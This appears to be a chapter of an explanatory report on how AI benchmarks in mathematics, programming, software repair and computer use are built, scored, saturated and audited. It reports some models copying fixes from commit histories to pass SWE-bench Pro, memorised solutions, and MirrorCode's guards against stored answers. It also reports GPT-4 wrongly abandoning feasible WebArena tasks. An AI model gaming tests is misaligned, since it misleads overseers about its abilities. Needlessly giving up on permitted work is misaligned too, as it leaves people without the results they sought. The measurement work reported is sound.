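Most of the famous open problems require a proof of a general statement, and this kind of verifier cannot check such a proof. In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI settled the most famous of these problems with a proof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof had used at the Olympiad.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from the estimate given by a known formula. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers the next day.

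*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians still have little idea why the proof works. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, recounts that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before he gave up on it as "slop".

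Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Williams reports. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can ever break down. OpenAI had released its own solution in September, but the new one was stronger.

### Why solved problems give no success rate

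These results show that people working with AI can answer questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. They don't show how often attempts succeed, because companies announce their successes but seldom their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call a list of solved problems "a numerator without a denominator". Such lists also tend to omit what each attempt cost and how much people helped.

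Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark to measure what share of the problems they attempt models can solve. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. For the benchmark, he chose 68 conjectures that looked difficult and interesting, each of which would earn a human solver a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

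GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none, nor did Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolve any. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

One success was on the first problem in Erdős's catalogue, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest is smaller. Erdős asked in the 1930s whether the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction of 2ⁿ, however small. This solution did not count towards the 3% because it cost $405, which was over the budget.

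Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems when given bigger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. The benchmark run had cost about $20,000. The Lean requirement probably also lowers the score, because a model may find a sound argument but fail to formalise it. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about points at unit distance, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

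By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 25% is not comparable to the 3% because it combines the efforts of everyone who tried, at unknown expense and after an unknown number of failures.

Success rates are much higher on research problems that people have already solved. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on results from mathematicians' own work, gave five systems ten problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts marked the answers in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and a system that made many calls to it solved nine for $1,888. These problems are far easier than conjectures on which specialists have been stuck for decades, because each is known to have a short proof.

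Some of Epoch AI's open problems allow partial progress, including the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. They can calculate new solutions from known ones, and the rank is the number of independent solutions they need to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not rise to 29 until 2024. A model that found a curve of higher rank would make measurable progress without settling the main question of whether ranks have an upper limit.

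## Writing short programs: HumanEval and programming contests

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks, to test Codex. Codex is an OpenAI model whose descendants power the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

### HumanEval and pass@k

HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes every unit test, of which there are 7.7 per problem on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, including solutions to many existing exercises.

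One of the easier problems is to add 1 to every number in a list, which Codex got right in 90% of its attempts. It succeeded in 17% of attempts when it had to add up the odd numbers in even positions. Given a function that scrambles text by rotating each group of three characters, it wrote a correct function to unscramble the text in 0.5% of attempts.

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem would give a noisy estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number, n (they used 200), counted the c attempts that passed every test, and calculated

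pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging over all of them. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two pass. There are ten possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Squaring the 60% failure rate looks like a simpler route, but it gives 64%, and on average it comes out too low.

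Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 attempts each (pass@100). Nearly a third of the problems must have been almost out of its reach, because 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them if they had been equally hard for it. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so matching that score in practice requires a way to pick out the correct attempt. A version of Codex with further training scored 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the best of 100, but only 44.5% when the model's own probabilities were used instead. Comparisons between models therefore usually use pass@1.

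### Saturation and stricter tests

GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on HumanEval, about the same as the 47.0% that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists for code-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model for programming. OpenAI reported 67.0% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic reported 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 93.7% for an upgraded version that October, which left about ten problems unsolved.

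Laboratories dropped HumanEval gradually. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) tabulates the results that developers reported for major models released from January 2025 onwards. The coding benchmarks in its key include LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, but not HumanEval. Developers still use HumanEval to check base models, which have not yet had the final stages of training. The best base model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) scored 76.8%.

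Some of the answers counted as correct in these scores were wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that requires a sorted list of the elements two lists share. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The function still passed all of HumanEval's tests for that problem because none of their inputs exposed the mistake.

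To catch such errors, the team built a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT first wrote about 30 test inputs for each problem, including awkward cases. A program then made about 1,000 more by changing these slightly, such as by removing an item from a list or adding 1 to a number. EvalPlus ran the model's function and a reference solution on every input and compared the outputs. The team counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem in HumanEval, and EvalPlus raised that to 764.

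GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. About one in seven of the GPT-4 solutions that had passed were therefore faulty. Two open models based on Code Llama overtook ChatGPT, though they had done no better than it on the original tests. But GPT-4 still led ChatGPT by 13 points, compared with 15 before, so the weak tests had inflated the two models' scores far more than they had inflated the apparent progress between them. Prompting and model versions made a larger difference, as both models' scores on the original tests were more than 20 points above those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

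Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, meant to check whether dates are valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

### What a contest rating measures

Programming contests provide a steady supply of new problems and a human standard to compare with. Codeforces, a website that holds them regularly, gives each contestant a rating similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Under the Elo model, the chance that a contestant rated A finishes ahead of one rated B is

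P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. This is the logistic curve again, scaled so that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

Laboratories usually estimate a model's rating from past contests. *Solvita* (2026) describes one method, which places the model in the official standings according to the problems it solved and its penalties. The method then finds the rating at which the expected number of people ahead of the model matches the actual number. For example, if three of ten contestants rated 1,600 finish ahead of the model, its estimated rating is about 1,747, because at that rating each contestant would have a 30% chance of beating it.

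The percentage of problems a model solves depends on which problems the tester chose, but a rating accounts for their difficulty by comparing the model with people who attempted the same ones. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems in five university contests from late 2025, with up to eight attempts at each problem, which was enough for a gold medal in all five contests.

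OpenAI's published ratings start at 260 for GPT-3.5 and 392 for GPT-4, which *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) places in the bottom 5% of contestants. In September 2024 OpenAI reported ratings of 808 for GPT-4o and 1,673 for the full o1, the latter better than 89% of contestants. That December it announced a rating of 2,727 for o3, four months before releasing the model. The rating rose by about 400 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and by about 1,900 in the seven months from GPT-4o to the announcement of o3. If the Elo model holds for such large rating gaps, o1 would finish ahead of GPT-4o about 145 times for every time it finished behind.

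Specialised systems did well in programming contests before reasoning models arrived. In December 2023, Google estimated that its AlphaCode 2 was better than 85% of contestants. As *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) explains, AlphaCode 2 generated a large number of programs, discarded those that failed to compile or gave wrong answers on sample inputs, and chose among the rest based on their behaviour.

Ratings from different laboratories are only roughly comparable. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows a model up to eight submissions per problem and deducts an expected penalty, whereas *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) ignores time penalties by treating every solution as if the model had submitted it at the start. Ratings are also less reliable for the strongest models. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the best models do so well in Codeforces' second division that their ratings there become statistical outliers.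 If nobody finishes ahead of a model, the results set no upper limit on its rating, so measuring it requires stronger opponents.

### Contests against the best programmers

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading contest for university students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the 2025 World Finals. Teams of three had five hours and one shared computer to solve 12 problems. A problem counted as solved only if the team's program passed every hidden test. Each wrong submission before that added 20 minutes to the team's time, which was used to break ties.

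OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 solved 11, and an unreleased reasoning model solved the last one and chose which answers to submit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the system had the same five hours as the students, and an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs.

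Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini solved Problem C, which no university team solved, within half an hour. The best human team solved all the other problems.

Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems went from the middle of the field to ahead of the best contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024, at the 49th percentile, and would have placed sixth among 330 contestants in 2025. In August 2026, a system built by Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.27. The IOI did not supervise the run, but the team carried it out before the problems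 became public and under the students' time and submission limits.

Part of that result came from inference compute. The team's method generates up to 200 programs for a problem, submits ten that behave differently, and uses their scores to guide the next round. Five rounds use all 50 submissions allowed to each contestant. On the 2025 problems, this raised the score of the team's small model from 291 to 468, past the gold threshold of 438.3. Human contestants can also learn from their scores, but they cannot write 200 programs between submissions.

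AI models faced their strongest human opponents at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where 12 of the world's best programmers compete. In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in the division for open-ended optimisation problems, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the other division, which requires exact and efficient solutions to mathematical problems.

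A year later OpenAI's system won both divisions. It solved all five problems in the exact division, including two that no finalist solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder. One problem took it about three hours and several failed attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said its system could not have solved most of the five six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the human finalists worked on the same problems at the same time.

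### LiveCodeBench and dated problems

Contests happen too rarely to test every new model, and old contest problems may be in the models' training data. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in March 2024, records when each problem first appeared, so testers can count only those published after a model's training data ends. The first version to cover a full year had 511 problems, published between May 2023 and May 2024 on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. LiveCodeBench left out the hardest contest problems because the models of the time would have solved almost none of them.

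Comparing scores by the problems' publication dates revealed contamination in several models. One DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from that September, the month the model was released. The monthly figures are noisy because there were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, but GPT-4o's score also dropped on problems published after its training data ended. The score of Codestral, a programming model from Mistral, fell from 36.5% to 28.3% on newer problems. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months, so it is unlikely that the other models' scores fell just because the later problems were harder.

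Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench's easy problems with HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with EvalPlus's stricter tests. Most commercial models did about equally well on both, but many open models with extra training for programming did well only on HumanEval+. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench. This weakness appears only on different problems, so adding more tests to each HumanEval problem could not have revealed it. GSM1k also used new problems to test models in mathematics.

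The table lists leading scores by model date. Developers reported most of the HumanEval scores and all of the Codeforces ratings, while the company Vals AI measured the LiveCodeBench scores.

| Date | HumanEval | Codeforces rating | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 48.1%, GPT-3.5 | 260, GPT-3.5 | – |
| End of 2023 | 88.4%, GPT-4 (Liu and colleagues) | 392, GPT-4 | – |
| End of 2024 | 93.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,673, o1; 2,727, o3 (unreleased) | 50.3%, o1 |
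| End of 2025 | – | – | 88.0%, GPT-5.2 Codex |
| September 2026 | – | – | 90.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 |

Vals AI classes LiveCodeBench as saturated and no longer runs it on new models (*LiveCodeBench*, 2026). Developers' own figures can be higher than Vals AI's. DeepSeek reported 93.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to There's AI For That's *LiveCodeBench*, while Vals AI measured about 87.5% for DeepSeek V4. The newest problems in Vals AI's version date from 2025, so models released in late 2026 may well have trained on all of them, and filtering problems by date no longer does much to prevent this.

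The LiveCodeBench score rose by 1.9 in log-odds in the five months from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to o3, but by only 0.6 in the 16 months from o3 to Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, scored slightly below o3. Yet during those 16 months, OpenAI's systems went from second place in one AtCoder division to first place in both. The slowdown on LiveCodeBench therefore reflects its shortage of hard problems more than the pace of progress in programming.

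## Fixing real software: SWE-bench

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote, whereas contest problems are fully specified and have short answers written from scratch. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built from this professional work, and the best model they tested that October solved about 2% of the tasks. By early 2026 the best model was solving four-fifths of a cleaned-up subset, and OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it.

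### One task from start to finish

The tasks come from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss it. Users open issues to report bugs or request features. A programmer can respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests on the code before and after each change. They kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

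One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The error message showed that the function had tried to use a variable called kern before giving it a value. The model receives this report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It has to find the function, work out why kern has no value for this input, and write a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

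A testing program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set failed on the old code, and here it checks that kernS now returns the right expression. The second set passed on the old code and must still pass, so a model cannot fix one function by breaking another. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The tests check only how the program behaves, so a pass does not mean the maintainers would accept the patch.

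Most of the repairs are small. The average human fix changed 33 lines in one or two files, but the average project had 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change.

### Scaffolds and the first tenfold gain

The models of 2023 could not read a whole project at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files that resembled the report and gave the model as many as would fit. The model had to write its patch in a single reply, without running any code. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks this way and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved four tasks (0.17%), the closest available result to a score for ChatGPT at its launch.

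The search caused some of the failures. In almost half of the tasks, it found none of the files that the human fix had changed, even with room for 27,000 tokens of code. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8% when it received the right files, and to 5.9% when it saw only the code within 15 lines of the human changes. It still failed 94% of the tasks with that help, so the model's own limits also kept its score low.

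Agents removed the need to guess which files mattered, because they let the model search the project, open and edit files, and run the code. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, lists a score of 12.5% for GPT-4 in March 2024 with a scaffold called SWE-agent, almost ten times what GPT-4 Turbo had scored with keyword search. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4's score varied by a similar factor, from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

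In the benchmark's first half-year, better scaffolds raised scores about tenfold, but a better model made much less difference. Claude 3 Opus, also from March 2024, scored 3.79% with the original keyword search, about twice Claude 2's score.

Later gains came mostly from the models, which evidently needed much less scaffolding as they improved. In August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the Verified subset with the best of several open-source scaffolds. According to the SWE-bench website, a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on the same subset in July 2025. The benchmark's own team built it with only 100 lines of Python.

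### The Verified subset

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and tasks that no model could solve would make the models look safer than they were. One such task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a patch had to produce a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on while discussing the pull request. The model could not see that discussion, and the user's report did not mention a warning.

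OpenAI hired 93 software developers to look for such faults in 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them rated each task, and the harshest rating counted. They found that 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the tasks that passed and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

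GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, about double its 16% on the full set, with no change to the model. Part of the increase came from Verified having easier tasks. The developers estimated that a programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks, and more than an hour for only 45. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

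In the best-known summary of progress on the benchmark, the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, the top score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, one of the largest one-year gains on any benchmark. SWE-bench Verified did not exist in 2023, so the first figure is a later rescoring, almost certainly of Claude 2 with keyword search. The second is the score OpenAI announced for o3 before releasing the model.

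The 2026 edition puts 2025 performance on Verified at "close to 100%" of a human baseline, which is different from the raw score. The highest raw score it gives for February 2026 is 76.8%, with every model running in mini-SWE-agent. The two editions also differ on 2024, for which the newer one shows about 60% of the human baseline. The earlier edition's raw score of 71.7% would be at least 71.7% of any baseline up to 100%, so the newer chart must use a lower raw score. It may leave out o3 because OpenAI had not yet released it.

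| Date | Model | Scaffold | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Keyword search | Full set | 2.0% |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | SWE-agent | Full set | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| December 2024 | o3, unreleased | OpenAI's own | Verified | 71.7% |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | Verified | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 76.8% |
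| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own | Verified | 93.9% |

The choice of tasks mattered throughout. As late as April 2025, the best agent on the full set had reached only about 34%.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

The record on Verified rose by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They judged that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, though all had passed the 2024 review.

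The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests load a function named get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior not described in the issue. One SymPy pull request had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three, but the task description included only the last.

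If 59.4% of the 138 tasks are faulty, that is 82 of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% was already close to the limit. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above it, at 93.9%, according to CodingFleet's *AI coding progress tracker*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation for the model. It must therefore have solved at least about 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers thought were nearly impossible. Some of the engineers' verdicts may have been too harsh, and a model can sometimes guess what a test expects.

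A model can also solve a task from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new setting called edit_only, which the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting "around 4.1 or 4.2", which are later versions.

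OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified, varying its prompts over 15 turns to draw out anything they had memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of an issue and its solution when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI published these as examples but did not say how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can correct the scores for memorisation. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for contamination in 2023 by comparing models' performance on issues from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But those models failed nearly every task, and their successors trained on several more years of public code.

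OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Not all did so immediately, as the Mythos Preview score shows, but CodingFleet notes that Anthropic published no separate Verified score for Claude Fable 5 in June. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch uses 484 of the tasks. It substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

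### Apollo Research's forecast

In February 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, forecast that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on Verified and agents with simple, general-purpose scaffolds would score 54%. It extrapolated the rise in models' ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, then estimated the benchmark score corresponding to each rating.

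The best agents scored 80.9%, a little below the forecast of 87%. The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low, as mini-SWE-agent had already reached 65% by July 2025 and 76.8% by February 2026. Apollo had warned that its method ignored recent gains from inference compute and might be too conservative. It expected elaborate scaffolds to add 33 points, but they added only about four. The best agents' shortfall may reflect the benchmark more than the models, since reaching 87% would have required solving some of the tasks that OpenAI later judged nearly impossible.

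### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing Verified with SWE-bench Pro. Like Verified, Pro takes its tasks from the history of real projects and uses hidden tests, but its tasks are longer and some come from private code. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in four programming languages, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*. Developers usually report scores on the 731 public tasks.

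Clauday reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro. Pro was meant to be harder even for a model that had never seen either test, so the comparison cannot support Clauday's conclusion that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage.

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). That is a gain of 2.6 in log-odds, compared with 0.35 for Verified in the six months to February 2026. Models were still improving quickly while the record on Verified barely moved.

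Some of the gain on Pro was spurious, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes, instead of solving the tasks.

OpenAI's own audit found the same kinds of faults as in Verified. A program flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the code. A researcher reviewed the agents' findings and declared 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks in groups of five judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

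Some of these faults can raise scores. For 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Most of the other faults make a correct solution fail. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That would put the highest legitimate score between 76% and 85%. The record of 80.3% is within that range, so Pro was probably saturated by the time OpenAI gave up on it.

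### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of a developer's work than repairs. An agent works in a command-line terminal and must complete tasks such as compiling a program, training a model or setting up a server without human help. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on version 2.0 rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% a year later. CodingFleet lists 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic found that the computing resources available to the agent can change these scores by several percentage points, which is a small part of the rise of more than 60 points since February 2025.

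The top score then fell again with the release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as a test of business workflows. The article reports a best score of 43.5%, by Claude Opus 5. A chart that joined the two versions would show a sharp drop in 2026, although the models improved that year.

The same team built Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientists' own research. Claude Opus 5 leads with 30.0%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4%.

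### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode instead measures how large a program a model can build by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the full benchmark in June. Models have to rebuild 25 existing programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptographic tools.

The agent can run the original program as often as it likes and see the output, but it cannot read the source code or use the internet. It also gets the documentation and some example tests. Afterwards, a separate computing environment runs the agent's version on hundreds or thousands of test cases, about a third of which the agent has never seen. The output has to match the original program's exactly in every case. Epoch AI uses the hidden cases to catch agents that merely store the right answers to the visible ones, and it removes the original program before scoring so that an agent's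 code cannot call it.

This design avoids most of the faults in SWE-bench. An agent that is unsure what the program should do can run it to find out, so vague descriptions matter much less. No test depends on function names. Contamination remains possible because most of the programs are open source. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember.

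The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. According to Epoch's announcement, as quoted by Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. One of Opus 4.7's successes was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, whereas the average SWE-bench repair changes 33 lines. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251.

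Epoch's current leaderboard uses a stricter test than the launch results did. It leaves out the smallest programs and has models write each of the other 15 in two languages, one of them the little-used Ada. It also allows up to ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the 56%.

### The same models on different tests

By late 2026 a model's coding score depended at least as much on the test as on the model. The table shows three cases in which one model has scores on two tests. The Fable 5 score on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

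| Model | First test | Score | Second test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | FrontierCode | 29.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench | 88.0% | Terminal-Bench-Science | 21.4% |

Scores on new benchmarks start low partly because their makers choose tasks that current models fail. Pigott (2026) did this openly in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, selecting 100 tasks that were difficult for the leading models of the time. Practising engineers wrote the requests. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Each task has a grader that awards partial credit. Before a task was included, its grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the untouched code zero. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, a difference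 that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%.

Using private code is another way to keep tests out of the training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in September with 38.8%. The benchmark has ten tasks, so each counts for ten percentage points.

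Models still struggled to succeed consistently on the hardest of these tests. Pigott ran each of seven models five times on every task, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs.

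## Operating computers and websites: WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld

In 2023, researchers began building benchmarks in which agents use a computer as most people do, through a web browser and desktop programs rather than a command-line terminal. The tasks include ordering from an online shop, searching several websites for a fact and editing a slide. People find most of these tasks easy, but GPT-4 failed about six in seven of them.

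### WebArena

Tests on live websites are hard to repeat because sites change and often block automated visitors. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a system for managing a shop's web pages. The copies contain data from real sites, and the benchmark also includes a map, a copy of Wikipedia and 812 tasks.

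In one task, the agent has to plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums. It must find the museums on Wikipedia, work out an efficient route on the map, and write the route into a software project's README file. A program then checks the contents of that file, so the agent can take any path through the websites. When a task calls for a written answer, the program checks for an exact match or certain required words, or GPT-4 judges whether the answer means the same as the reference answer.

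Five graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 WebArena tasks, while the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the full set. GPT-3.5 completed 8.75%, which is the closest available figure to a score for ChatGPT at its launch.

Some WebArena tasks are impossible by design, so Zhou and colleagues at first told the agents to stop if they thought a task could not be done. GPT-4 then wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70%. When they removed the instruction, its score rose to 14.41%.

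### GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing some arithmetic. One of the easier questions asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The answer is 90. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who looks smaller, find the astronaut group that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew. The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes.

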